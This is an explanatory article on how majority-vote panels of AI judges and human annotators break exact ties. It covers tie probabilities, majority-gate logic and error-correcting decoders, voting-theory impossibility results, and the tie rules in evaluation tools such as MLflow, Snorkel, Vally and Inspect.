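# Tie-breaking in majority votes among AI judges and human annotators

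## How panels of judges reach an exact split

Developers of AI systems use majority voting to grade model outputs and label training data. They show the same item to several judges, count the verdicts, and keep the label that more than half of the judges chose. A judge may be a person (a human annotator) or a language model instructed to grade a piece of work (an AI judge). Judges whose verdicts are counted together form a panel, and repeated calls to a single model also count as a panel. When two or more labels share the highest number of votes, the panel has reached an exact split, or tie, and a tie rule has to determine the result. A developer may have written that rule down, or it may merely follow from how the code compares two numbers.

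Panels exist because single judges make mistakes. McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, point out that human annotators may lack expertise on a particular item, misread the task or click the wrong label. A second and third annotator can outvote the mistake. The same reasoning carried over to AI judges, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists "multi-judge consensus" among the usual methods of model-based grading. The mathematical argument dates to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If each judge is right more than half the time and the judges err independently, the majority of an odd panel is right more often than one judge, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows. If three such judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time.

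Real panels of AI judges gain less than that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. On one of the datasets, the panel was right on 77.7% of items and the best single model on 84.2%. But identifying the best model requires correct labels, so someone without them may still prefer a panel.

### Majority, plurality and threshold

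The simplest verdict is pass or fail. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) test how well AI systems read Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. They grade long answers by breaking the reference answer into small claims that a judge can pass or fail one at a time. A question about the purchase of an invented company, with revenue of $1.5 billion and an EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) margin of 28%, has 49 claims. One is that the response calculates EBITDA for 2024 as $420 million, with anything from $400 million to $440 million acceptable.

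Suppose a response gives the revenue and the margin and uses $420 million in a later sum, but never labels that figure as EBITDA. Two careful judges could disagree on whether it passes. In the benchmark, three AI judges vote on each claim, and the claim passes if a majority, at least two, pass it.

With a fourth judge and "cannot assess" as an additional answer, two judges might pass the EBITDA claim, one fail it and one answer "cannot assess". "Pass" then has a plurality, the largest number of votes, but not a majority, because it has only half of the total. A third kind of rule, a threshold, fixes in advance how many matching votes a label needs. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) use an adjustable threshold of k votes out of n in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*. At k = 1 any plurality wins, at k = n only a unanimous panel decides, and the outcome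 is "no consensus" whenever no answer reaches k or the two leading answers tie. Under their rule, the EBITDA claim passes at k = 2 and gets no consensus at k = 3.

A fixed threshold may also stop requiring a majority when the number of judges changes. "At least two passes" is a majority of three judges but only half of four. If a developer adds a fourth judge without raising the threshold, the code returns a pass when the votes split two to two, and nothing in the output shows the tie.

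### Four routes to a tie

A panel with an even number of judges can split equally on any binary question, such as two against two. On a scale with more than two levels, the equivalent is an average exactly halfway between two levels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used human ratings of essays by language learners as reference labels, and 46.8% of those labels were halfway between two levels before rounding.

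An odd number of judges prevents an exact split only as long as every judge returns a usable verdict. Calls to a model can hang or fail, and a model can answer in a form that the software cannot read. Such failures can be rare but unevenly spread across a panel. Kohli counted 28 unreadable answers, fewer than one in a thousand judgments, and 21 of them came from one model. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), one of three judges gave an unreadable answer in one case, and the researchers omitted that case from their breakdown of 3–0 and 2–1 decisions. A judge may also be excluded by design, as in *DLawBench* (2026), a legal benchmark that recuses a judge from the same vendor as the system under test.

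If a panel of three loses a judge, how often the other two split depends on which judge is missing. Shaik and colleagues removed each of their three judges in turn. The remaining two split on 11.1% of claims without Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14.0% without Claude Opus 4.6, and 22.0% without GPT-5.4 Thinking. Claude passed 63.5% of claims and Gemini passed 41.7%, so they had to disagree on at least 21.8%. Since they split on 22.0%, almost every split must have been a pass from Claude and a fail from Gemini. A tie rule that always returns "fail" for this pair therefore gives nearly the same results as asking Gemini alone, and one that always returns "pass" gives nearly the same results as asking Claude alone.

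A single judge can also produce a tie. To compare two answers to the EBITDA question, evaluators often ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. This guards against position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer the first or second answer regardless of content. A judge that changes its choice with the order has cast one vote for each answer. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found this on 14.7% of items with MiniMax-M2.7 and on 32% with the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Four votes per item can also split evenly, and *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) has a separate rule for two-to-two splits.

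An odd number of judges can still tie when there are three or more labels. Kohli's nine judges tied on 11 of 1,000 items in one three-label dataset, seven times as 4–4–1 and four times as 3–3–3, and on 4 of 1,000 in another. The same panel could not tie on two-label tasks. A pass/fail question in effect has three labels if judges may also answer "cannot assess", so three judges can return one pass, one fail and one abstention on the EBITDA claim.

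### How often independent judges tie

For an even panel and a binary label, the chance of a tie follows from a short calculation. Take 2m judges, each right with probability p, and assume for now that they err independently. A tie requires exactly m right verdicts and m wrong ones. Any particular arrangement of that kind, say the first m judges right and the rest wrong, has probability p^m (1 − p)^m. The number of such arrangements is the number of ways to choose which m of the 2m judges are right, written C(2m, m) and equal to (2m)! / (m! m!). Multiplying the two gives

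P(tie) = C(2m, m) p^m (1 − p)^m.

For four judges at p = 0.8 this is 6 × 0.64 × 0.04 = 0.1536, or about 15.4%.

| Number of judges | p = 0.9 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 32.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 15.4% | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 20.1% | 24.6% |

Ties are most common at p = 0.5, where each judge does no better than guessing, and they become rarer as judges improve or the panel grows. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that under plurality voting the chance of a tie approaches zero for very large panels, but it falls slowly on the hardest items. At p = 0.5, a panel of 100 still ties about 8% of the time.

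In small panels, the tie rule decides many items. With four judges at p = 0.8, the majority is wrong on only 2.7% of items, so exact splits outnumber majority errors by more than five to one. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how often failed calls lead to ties. If each call fails independently once in a hundred times, a three-judge panel shrinks to two on about 2.9% of items, and at p = 0.8 about a third of those split. A panel sized to avoid ties therefore has roughly one per hundred items.

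The weak point of the calculation is that it uses a single value of p for all items. Items differ in difficulty, and ties are more common on the hard ones. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three doctoral students apply the same written coding rules to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, giving each text a yes-or-no label. For each text, the researchers computed 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. This is the two-judge case of the formula above, the chance that two votes drawn at random from the models differ. In the studies where the students agreed with one another relatively well, the average was 0.075 on texts where all three gave the same label and 0.250 on texts where they did not. In the remaining studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

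The students' agreement rates imply that they split on roughly 28% of the texts, and that these texts account for about 55% of the disagreement between pairs of models. With two judges, then, hard items produce a little over half of the ties, and their share rises quickly as the panel grows. In a hypothetical test, eight items in ten are easy (p = 0.95) and two in ten are toss-ups (p = 0.5), for an average of 0.86. Applying the formula to that average predicts ties on 24.1% of items for two judges and 0.6% for ten. The true rates for this mixture are 17.6% and 4.9%, and with ten judges practically every tie comes from the toss-ups. Someone who adds judges to eliminate ties should expect some to remain on items where the evidence or the question is unclear.

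Some of that difficulty comes from the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the coding rules for one study with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but two of the smaller models did worse under the longer rules. Anthropic similarly advises test writers that a good task is one on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. Stating in the EBITDA claim whether an unlabeled $420 million counts would probably settle more votes than adding a fifth judge.

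Independence also fails, because judges tend to be wrong about the same items. For two judges with the same accuracy p and error correlation ρ, the chance of a tie drops to 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). With the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured on one dataset, two judges at p = 0.8 would tie on 19.5% of items instead of 32%. Repeated calls to one model are even more strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 in tests by Yang and colleagues on one benchmark. A low tie rate can therefore mean either that the judges are accurate or that they make the same errors.

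### What a pipeline can do with a split

When a vote is tied, a pipeline can give every tied item the same default label, such as zero, fail or refusal. It can use a fair-coin rule, which picks among the tied labels with equal probability. It can also record no verdict, which is called abstention. Abstention lowers coverage, the share of items on which the panel returns a verdict, and McCluskey and colleagues warn that in training data it tends to remove the difficult cases a model most needs to learn from. Finally, the pipeline can escalate the item to a further judge, a human expert or another kind of check.

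## Why a majority gate with an even number of inputs outputs zero

Engineers were giving tied votes a default label of zero decades before anyone used AI judges. The convention belongs to the majority function of Boolean logic, which takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1. In every other case it outputs 0, and an exact half is one of those other cases. A circuit that computes the function is a majority gate. The formula, explained in Wikipedia's *Majority function*, is

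Majority(x₁, …, xₙ) = ⌊1/2 + (x₁ + … + xₙ − 1/2) / n⌋

The half brackets mean "round down to a whole number". If s of the inputs are 1, the expression inside the brackets reaches 1 once s is at least (n + 1)/2. For four inputs that is 2.5, so the gate outputs 1 only when at least three inputs are 1. Without the "− 1/2", the expression would reach 1 once s equals n/2, and two ones out of four would be enough. The "− 1/2" therefore makes the gate output 0 on a tie. It makes no difference for odd n, because (n + 1)/2 is then the first whole number above n/2.

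| Ones among four inputs | Number of patterns | Value before rounding | Output | Value without "− 1/2" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.875 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.125 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.375 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Four judges can vote in 16 possible patterns, six of which are ties. Because the gate outputs 0 on ties, it outputs 1 on only 5 patterns and 0 on the other 11. Dropping the tie-breaking term reverses those numbers. If each judge voted by tossing a coin, each would pass half of all items, but the panel would pass about 31%.

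The bias toward zero can also come from the wiring, without any count of the ones. *4-Input Majority Voting Logic (Favoring Logic 0)*, a circuit GGoodwin posted on the Multisim design site, feeds each of the six pairs of inputs into a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 0. A final NOR gate combines the six results. On a two–two split, exactly one pair consists of two zeros, so its gate outputs 1 and the final output is 0. The final output is 1 only when three or four inputs are 1, because then no pair consists of two zeros.

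A 4-input majority gate gives the same output as a 5-input gate with its fifth input fixed at 0, since both output 1 only if at least three of the other four inputs are 1. Likewise, four judges with ties labeled "fail" by default give the same results as a panel of five in which the fifth judge fails everything.

Logic does not require a tie to produce zero. Boolean Zoo's wiki entry *Majority* codes the two values as −1 and 1, adds the inputs, and outputs 1 if the sum is zero or more. A tie therefore gives 1, though the entry notes that any other tie-breaking rule would work. Changing "zero or more" to "more than zero" would make a tie give −1. The hardware encyclopedia WikiChip defines the function only for an odd number of inputs, so ties cannot occur, and some models of gene networks break ties at random.

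### When zero means "no error"

A standard reference for the zero-biased 4-input gate is Peterson and Weldon's textbook *Error-Correcting Codes* (1972), and the default had a sound reason in error correction. The sender of a message adds extra bits so that the receiver can find and repair bits that noise has flipped. One way to repair them is majority-logic decoding, in which several calculations each estimate the same bit and the decoder uses the majority result.

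In the version Massey developed in *Threshold Decoding* (1963), each vote indicates whether noise flipped a particular bit, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. The votes come from parity checks. The sender chooses extra bits so that certain groups of bits contain an even number of ones, and the receiver counts the ones in each group as it arrived. An even count gives 0 and an odd count gives 1. Massey combines these checks into a set in which every check includes the bit being examined and any other bit appears in at most one check. If noise flipped only the bit being examined, every check gives 1, whereas flipping some other bit changes at most one check.

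Massey proves that with four such checks the majority is right whenever noise has flipped no more than two of the bits involved, provided that a tie counts as 0. If the bit under examination is intact, two flipped bits elsewhere can spoil at most two checks. At least two checks still give 0, so the vote is either a win for 0 or a two–two tie. If noise did flip the bit, at most one other bit is flipped, which can spoil only one check, so at least three checks give 1. Within the limit of two errors, a tie can therefore occur only if the bit is intact, so counting it as 0 is always correct.

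A fifth check would let the decoder detect three errors, by reporting an error whenever 1 wins by three votes to two, but it would not raise the limit on how many errors the decoder can correct.

A more obvious justification for the default is that most bits arrive intact, so "no error" is the better guess before any check has voted. Massey does not use that argument for this rule, which rests on counting errors. He brings in the prior probability with another method, which picks the more probable answer given all the checks. If the checks are equally reliable, the decoder concludes that noise flipped the bit only if

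(votes for 1 − votes for 0) × log(q/p) > log(q₀/p₀),

where p is the chance that a check misleads, p₀ is the chance that noise flips the bit, q = 1 − p and q₀ = 1 − p₀. On a tie the left side is zero. The right side is positive whenever a bit is more likely to arrive intact than flipped, so the answer is again 0.

The formula can also overrule a majority. Suppose that noise flips one bit in a hundred and that each check's vote is wrong one time in ten, which is about the error rate when a check covers eleven other bits. After a tie, the chance that noise flipped the bit is still 1%, because the votes cancel. A three-to-one vote for "flipped" raises it to 45%, but the decoder still outputs 0. Only a unanimous vote for "flipped", which raises the chance to 98.5%, changes the output.

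In Massey's first circuit, the votes estimate whether a received bit is in error, so outputting zero on a tie leaves the bit unchanged. Massey also describes a second circuit, whose votes estimate the original message bit and include the received bit as one additional vote. Four checks then give five votes, and the received bit decides when the checks split evenly. Three checks give four votes, which can tie. To match the first circuit, Massey has the decoder keep the received bit on a tie, so the output can be either 0 or 1.

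Coding theorists treat the tie rule as a matter of convenience when the votes estimate the bit itself and neither value means "no error". Ly, Soljanin and Whiting (2026) study codes for data storage in *Majority-Logic Decoding of Binary Locally Recoverable Codes*. In these codes, several separate groups of stored bits can each reconstruct a damaged one. They call the tie rule arbitrary, and their formula outputs 1 if at least half of the votes are 1. However, they count every tie as a failure when they calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. For the earlier panel of four judges who are each right 80% of the time, this gives a failure rate of 18.1%, most of it from ties.

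### A decoder that looks for more evidence

*Modified Threshold Decoder for Convolutional Codes* (Cain, 1972), a patent assigned to Radiation Incorporated, breaks ties by using information that is not in the votes. The code in its main example can in principle correct any two errors, but a conventional majority decoder would need five independent estimates of each message bit to do so, and the code yields only four. Cain lists 17 pairs of errors that split the estimates two to two.

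His receiver also computes a syndrome, a string of bits that depends only on the errors and not on the message. The syndrome is all zeros if there were no errors, and each pattern of errors that the code can correct has its own syndrome. The decoder first takes the vote, using a majority gate that outputs 1 if at least three of the four estimates are 1 and sends a separate tie signal on the six patterns that split evenly. If there is a tie, a logic circuit uses six bits of the syndrome to identify which estimate is wrong, then removes or corrects it. If it removes the estimate, the right value has a two-to-one majority among the remaining three.

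With this addition the decoder corrects every pair of errors and many triple errors. The addition cannot help when three errors corrupt three different estimates, because the vote is then three to one for the wrong value and no tie signal appears. Votes from AI judges come with no syndrome to show which judge was wrong. The nearest equivalent is a further check on the item itself. As in Cain's circuit, a pipeline that runs such checks only on ties will miss items on which most judges made the same mistake.

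### Why every rule has to favor something

Most grading questions have no natural "no error" answer, and their wording can determine which label gets the zero. Suppose four judges split two to two on the earlier claim that a response calculates EBITDA for 2024. If 1 means that it does, a zero-biased gate returns 0 and the claim fails. If a developer instead asks whether the response omits the figure, judges with the same opinions still split two to two. The gate again returns 0, but 0 now means that the response includes the figure, so the claim passes.

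Any other deterministic rule that always returns pass or fail must also treat either the labels or the judges unequally when the vote is tied. Suppose judges A and B pass the claim, C and D fail it, and the rule returns "pass". If all four judges reverse their votes, a rule that treats the two labels alike has to return "fail". But the new votes are the old ones with A and B trading places with C and D, so a rule that treats all judges alike has to return "pass" again. No rule can do both, and starting from "fail" leads to the same contradiction. The argument works for any even panel, because swapping the labels on an exact split always produces another exact split.

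*Voting System* (Shin, 2026), a solution to a problem posed at the Korean university KAIST, gives the proof in one line of algebra. Let the labels be 1 and −1. If a rule treats all judges alike, its verdict depends only on the number of votes for each label, so we can write it as g(a, b), where a is the number of votes for 1 and b the number for −1. If the rule also treats the labels alike, swapping the two counts reverses the verdict, so g(b, a) = −g(a, b). With k votes on each side, this gives g(k, k) = −g(k, k), which neither 1 nor −1 satisfies.

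Shin proves that, for an odd panel, majority voting is the only monotone rule that treats judges alike and labels alike. A rule is monotone if a judge who switches to a label never turns the verdict against it. If a is larger than b, monotonicity gives g(a, b) ≥ g(b, a), and the right side equals −g(a, b), so g(a, b) must be 1. Monotonicity is necessary because a rule that always returned the minority's label would also treat judges alike and labels alike.

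In voting theory, anonymity means treating voters equally, neutrality means treating options equally, and resolvability means always returning a single decision. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) uses the term "ANR impossibility" for cases in which no rule has all three properties. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) recounts Moulin's 1983 study of when a rule with all three exists for voters who rank all the options. One exists whenever the number of voters shares no factor above 1 with m!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m, where m is the number of options. With two options, m! is 2, so any odd number of voters works. With three, it is 6, so five or seven voters work but nine do not, because nine can split evenly among the three options, as Kohli's nine judges did on four items.

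Five judges who each name a single label can still tie 2–2–1 among three labels, because they give less information than voters who rank every option. Bubboloni and Gori (2017) observe in *Breaking ties in collective decision making* that many classical voting rules guarantee a single result only when there are two alternatives and an odd number of voters. They treat a tie-breaking rule as a refinement of the original rule that keeps every clear result and chooses among the options only when they tie.

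### May's theorem and the price of each tie rule

The best-known result on majority voting between two options avoids the contradiction by allowing a third outcome. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) considers voters who prefer one option, prefer the other, or are indifferent. In the notation of Hansen's *Kenneth O. May* (2009), each voter's preference and the group's decision can be 1, −1 or 0. Under simple majority decision, the group's decision is whichever of 1 and −1 more voters chose, or 0 if equal numbers chose each.

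May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. It returns one option, the other, or indifference for every set of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and is positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if the group is indifferent and one voter then moves toward an option, the group's decision becomes that option. A rule that meets all four conditions must therefore return indifference on an exact split.

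May's 0 is easy to confuse with the gate's 0. In May's scheme, 0 is halfway between the two options and favors neither, but a Boolean gate has only two outputs, so its 0 is one of the labels. A developer who codes "pass" as 1 and "fail" as 0 and returns 0 on ties, as some evaluation software does, records every tie as a fail.

The responsiveness condition keeps indifference rare. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* points out that many other rules also treat all voters alike and all options alike, including a two-thirds rule that returns indifference unless at least two-thirds of the voters prefer the same option. Suppose two judges pass an item, two fail it and a fifth is undecided. If the fifth passes it, majority voting returns "pass", but the two-thirds rule still returns no verdict because three votes out of five are less than two-thirds. Simple majority returns no verdict only when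 the two sides have equal votes.

Breaking ties in an even panel requires a compromise. A default label treats the labels unequally, while a deciding judge, such as a chair whose vote counts double on a tie, treats the judges unequally. These are the two standard deterministic methods in voting theory, and *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) shows that for both, the chance of unequal treatment shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of voters. In the worst case, enlarging the panel therefore reduces that chance only slowly, as it did for ties on toss-up items.

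Breaking ties with a fair coin treats both labels and all judges alike, but the same votes can then produce different verdicts on different runs. Recording no verdict for a tie also treats them alike and gives the same result on every run, but it leaves the tied items undecided.

The proof applies only to rules that use the votes alone. Cain's decoder avoids this limit by using the syndrome, and a pipeline can do the same if it has other evidence about the item. Massey's default can favor one label because the parity checks guarantee that a tie within the error limit means "no error". Ties among judges come with no such guarantee, so a default of "fail" or "refuse" needs other support, such as the share of items for which that label is correct or the relative harm of the two possible mistakes.

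## What evaluation software does with a tie

Developers who combine verdicts often use a library's vote counter, which has its own tie rule. For example, when judges split evenly (one pass and one fail, or two of each) on the earlier claim that a response calculates EBITDA for 2024, the result depends on the tool and its settings. The claim can fail, pass, get a random verdict, get the verdict of the first judge in a list, or get no verdict.

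### Tools that sort the labels

MLflow is an open-source platform for building and evaluating AI applications, and its function `majority_vote` combines the results of several judges. The function counts how often each label occurs and, if several labels tie for the highest count, returns the one that comes first in lexicographic order, which is alphabetical order extended to digits, punctuation and capitals. "Fail" comes before "pass", so the EBITDA claim fails on both splits. MLflow's built-in judges answer "yes" or "no", and a tie between them returns "no". A tie between True and False returns "False".

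A comment in the code warns against using the function for numerical scores, because text order puts 10 before 9. If two judges rate an answer 9 and 10, the function would return 10, but if they rate it 8 and 9, it would return 8.

Capitalization also affects the result, because the function does not standardize spelling before it counts and Python sorts capital letters before lowercase ones. If three judges return "pass", "Pass" and "Fail", the function counts three different labels and returns "Fail", although two of the judges passed the claim. The built-in judges standardize their answers, so this can only happen with judges that a developer writes.

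The verdict for a tie looks like any other "fail", but the function includes the vote counts in each verdict's explanation, so someone who opens the log can spot the tie. If a judge returns no value, MLflow stops with an error, so a panel of three can't shrink to two and then tie.

The Python library scikit-learn has a similar rule for combining trained classifiers. In an older release, *_voting.py* (Raschka, Louppe and colleagues) first replaces the labels with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, in sorted order. It then picks the number with the most votes. If there is a tie, it picks the smallest of the tied numbers, so the label that comes first in sorted order wins. With the labels "fail" and "pass", "fail" becomes 0 and wins every tie.

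Scikit-learn's developers test for this behavior. In *test_voting.py*, two classifiers sort iris flowers by species. On one flower, the first predicts species 2 and the second predicts species 1, and the test requires their combined prediction to be species 1.

Counting labels this way is called "hard" voting and is the default in scikit-learn's *VotingClassifier*. The alternative, "soft" voting, averages the probabilities the classifiers assign to each label. If one of two classifiers gives "pass" a probability of 90% and the other gives it 40%, the hard vote is tied and the result is "fail". Soft voting averages the two probabilities to 65% and returns "pass".

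Users can also give some classifiers more weight than others, and unequal weights can make a panel with an odd number of members tie. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the first classifier ties with the other two when they agree on a different label. Decimal weights can instead hide a tie. On most computers 0.1 + 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3, so two classifiers with weights 0.1 and 0.2 that agree on a label beat a third with weight 0.3, whatever the labels are.

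Some research that uses language models to label text also breaks ties alphabetically. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had eleven models label samples from four datasets. They combined the labels with Crowd-Kit, a Python library for aggregating annotations, and broke ties lexicographically. Eleven models cannot tie when labelling film reviews as positive or negative, provided that every model returns a label. But the protocol recommends 10 to 15 models, and with ten, a review with a five–five split would be labelled negative.

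Eleven models can tie on the news dataset, which has four topics: Business, Sci/Tech, Sports and World. If five choose World, five choose Business and one chooses Sports, the result is Business because it comes first alphabetically. World comes last, so it loses every tie.

The tie rule also affects how the protocol rates the models. de-Marcos and colleagues score each model by how often it matches the majority label, then use those scores as weights when they measure how uncertain the panel is. In the five–five–one example, only the models that chose Business gain credit, purely because of the topics' names. The effect should be small where the models mostly agree, but it matters more on ambiguous texts, which the uncertainty measure is meant to detect.

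### A choice of policies in Snorkel

Snorkel, a library for creating training labels from several imperfect sources, lets the user choose what happens on a tie. The "abstain" policy returns −1, which means "no label". The "true-random" policy picks one of the tied labels at random, so repeated runs can give different results. The "random" policy uses a deterministic hash to pick one, so the choice looks arbitrary but is repeatable.

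The library treats two labels as tied if their probabilities differ by less than 0.00001. A tolerance like this catches ties that rounding errors would otherwise hide, as in the example with decimal weights.

The default policy varies by version and function. In Snorkel 0.9.1, the `predict` method used the repeatable random choice by default. Newer documentation gives "abstain" as the default for `predict`, but "random" for the separate function that converts probabilities into labels. A developer who keeps the default could therefore get a label for every tied item in one release and −1 in another. Any later step that averages the labels has to remove the −1s first, or each tie will count as worse than a fail.

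Snorkel Flow, Snorkel AI's commercial product, combines the labels of human annotators. It breaks ties at random, using a seed fixed in advance.

### A tie that passes in Vally

Vally, Microsoft's evaluation tool for AI agents, resolves the test vote in the opposite direction from the alphabetical tools. According to Microsoft's *Grader*, each judge on a panel gives a score, which the tool converts to a scale from 0 to 1. The tool then combines the scores and passes the item if the result meets a threshold, 0.5 by default. Under the "majority" setting, the combined score is 1 if more than half of the judges pass the item, the mean of the scores if the judges tie, and 0 otherwise.

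If the judges give only 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, one of each has a mean of

(1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

A two-two split also averages 0.5, which meets the threshold, so the EBITDA claim passes on both splits. An example in the documentation raises the threshold to 0.6, where the claim fails. A developer who raises the threshold to make the panel slightly stricter may not realize that this also reverses the result of every such tie.

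The mean is more useful when judges give graded scores, as they do under the tool's default five-point scale. Suppose one judge gives 1.0 and the other 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5 they disagree about whether the item passes, but their mean is 0.7, so it passes. With scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the mean is 0.4 and the item fails. The tool breaks these ties by using how strongly each judge leans. Plain pass/fail scores don't include that information, so the threshold alone determines the outcome.

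Microsoft offers three other ways to combine scores. The mean and the median both give 0.5 on a two–two split, which passes at the default threshold. The minimum gives 0, so a single failing score fails the item. With every method, the tool first drops any judge that times out or returns an invalid response. A panel of three can therefore become a panel of two without stopping the evaluation, though the results list the dropped judges.

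### How Inspect changed its rule

Inspect is the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Until September 2026, its panels of AI graders returned the most common grade and broke ties by the order in which the developer had listed the graders. A grade now needs a strict majority. If no grade has one, Inspect leaves the item unscored and omits it from the averages. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records this change under version 0.3.262, dated September 2, and marks it as breaking, meaning that existing evaluations may behave differently after an update.

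The older rule, called "mode", is still available. On a one–one or two–two split between "correct" and "incorrect", the grade chosen by the first grader in the list wins. The first grader thus has a casting vote, like the chair in the voting-theory example, but only because of its position in the list. With two graders, the second has no influence, because the result is always the first grader's verdict.

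Inspect's documentation is inconsistent about which rule applies. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* still shows a panel that uses "mode" and describes this as roughly how the built-in graders work. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* (the function reference) and the explanation of grader panels in UK AISI's *Model Grading* both list "majority" as the default. The changelog entry shows that "majority" is the newer rule, so *Multiple Scorers* is out of date on this point. Anyone comparing panel results from before and after September 2026 needs to know which version of Inspect produced them.

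Inspect requires a majority of the full panel, including graders whose answers it cannot read. Suppose four judges assess the EBITDA claim and return two passes, one fail and one unreadable answer. Inspect leaves the claim unscored, because two votes are not more than half of four. Vally drops the unreadable answer and passes the claim by two votes to one. MLflow reports an error if the unreadable answer arrives as a missing value.

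A panel with an odd number of graders in Inspect can also end without a majority. If a developer allows partial credit, the possible grades are correct, partially correct and incorrect, and three graders may each choose a different one. Inspect then leaves the item unscored but keeps the individual votes in the log, so the developer can apply another tie rule later without grading the item again.

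In Inspect, a reducer is a function that combines several scores into one. Going by the descriptions in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, two correct and two incorrect grades become 0.5 under "mean", 1 under "max" and "at_least_2", and 0 under "at_least_3", while "collect" keeps all four grades as a list. Reducers also combine the scores from epochs, which are repeated runs of the same test item. The default for epochs is the mean, so an AI system that succeeds in two runs out of four gets half credit.

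That half credit can turn into a full pass at a later step. An example metric in the same documentation calculates the share of items that score "at or above" a threshold of 0.5. If a developer applies it after averaging four runs, an item with two successes and two failures counts as a pass.

### The same votes under each rule

The tie rule matters most when the judges differ in strictness, as Claude and Gemini did in the benchmark by Shaik and colleagues. They split on 22.0% of claims and both passed about 41.6%. If a developer gave each tool only these two judges' pass/fail votes, the results would be approximately as follows.

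| Tool and setting | Result on a split | Claims that pass |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow or scikit-learn, labels "pass" and "fail" | Fail | 41.6% |
| Inspect, "mode", Gemini listed first | Gemini's verdict | 41.7% |
| Snorkel, "true-random" | Either label | 52.6% on average |
| Inspect, "mode", Claude listed first | Claude's verdict | 63.5% |
| Vally, "majority", threshold 0.5 | Pass | 63.6% |
| Vally, "majority", threshold 0.6 | Fail | 41.6% |
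| Inspect, "majority" | No verdict | 41.6%, with 22.0% unscored |

Either swapping two names in a list or moving Vally's threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 would raise the pass rate by almost 22 percentage points without changing any votes. Someone who saw only the final pass rate could easily mistake the increase for a real improvement in the system under test.

### Tie rules hidden in ordinary code

Many developers count votes with a line or two of their own code, and that code contains a tie rule whether or not they intended one. The table shows some common expressions, where `n` is the number of judges and `votes` is a list with 1 for each pass and 0 for each fail.

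| Expression | Result on a one–one or two–two split |
|---|---|
| `passes > n / 2` | Fail |
| `passes >= n / 2` | Pass |
| `round(passes / n)` in Python | Fail |
| `Math.round(passes / n)` in JavaScript | Pass |
| `argmax([fails, passes])` | Fail |
| `argmax([passes, fails])` | Pass |
| `median_low(votes)` | Fail |
| `median_high(votes)` | Pass |

The first two lines differ by one character and give the same result for every odd panel, so a developer who tests with three or five judges will not notice the difference. Another common majority check requires at least `(n + 1) // 2` passes, where the double slash divides and rounds down. This is a majority for any odd panel, but for four judges it requires only two passes, so a tie counts as a pass.

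The two rounding functions disagree because Python rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, while JavaScript rounds it up. Python therefore turns 0.5 into 0. On a five-point scale, it turns an average of 2.5 into 2 but an average of 3.5 into 4. For the essay ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the rounding rule would determine nearly half of the reference labels.

`Argmax` returns the position of the largest number in a list, and common implementations return the first position if several numbers are equally large. A tie between pass and fail then goes to whichever count the developer listed first. Python's `max` function and its standard tool for finding the most common item in a list also return the first of the tied items.

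The order of AI judges' votes may change between runs. Software often sends the item to all the judges at once and adds each vote to the list as it arrives. If the code returns whichever tied label appeared first, the fastest judge decides the tie. The same four votes can produce a pass on one run and a fail on the next, depending on how busy each company's servers were. Sorting the votes by judge before counting them prevents this, but the judge sorted first then decides every tie.

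Python's `median_low` and `median_high` return the lower and higher of the two middle values in a list of even length. Its ordinary `median` averages the two, so a tie between 0 and 1 votes gives 0.5, and the outcome depends on the threshold applied next.

### Whether ties go to refusal

None of these tie rules treats refusal as a special case. A tied vote becomes a refusal, or a fail, when the rule favors the position of that label. Under an alphabetical rule, the position depends on how the developer worded the labels.

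| Labels | Label that wins a tie |
|---|---|
| no, yes | no |
| fail, pass | fail |
| harmful, harmless | harmful |
| correct, incorrect | correct |
| safe, unsafe | safe |
| complied, refused | complied |
| cannot assess, fail, pass | cannot assess |

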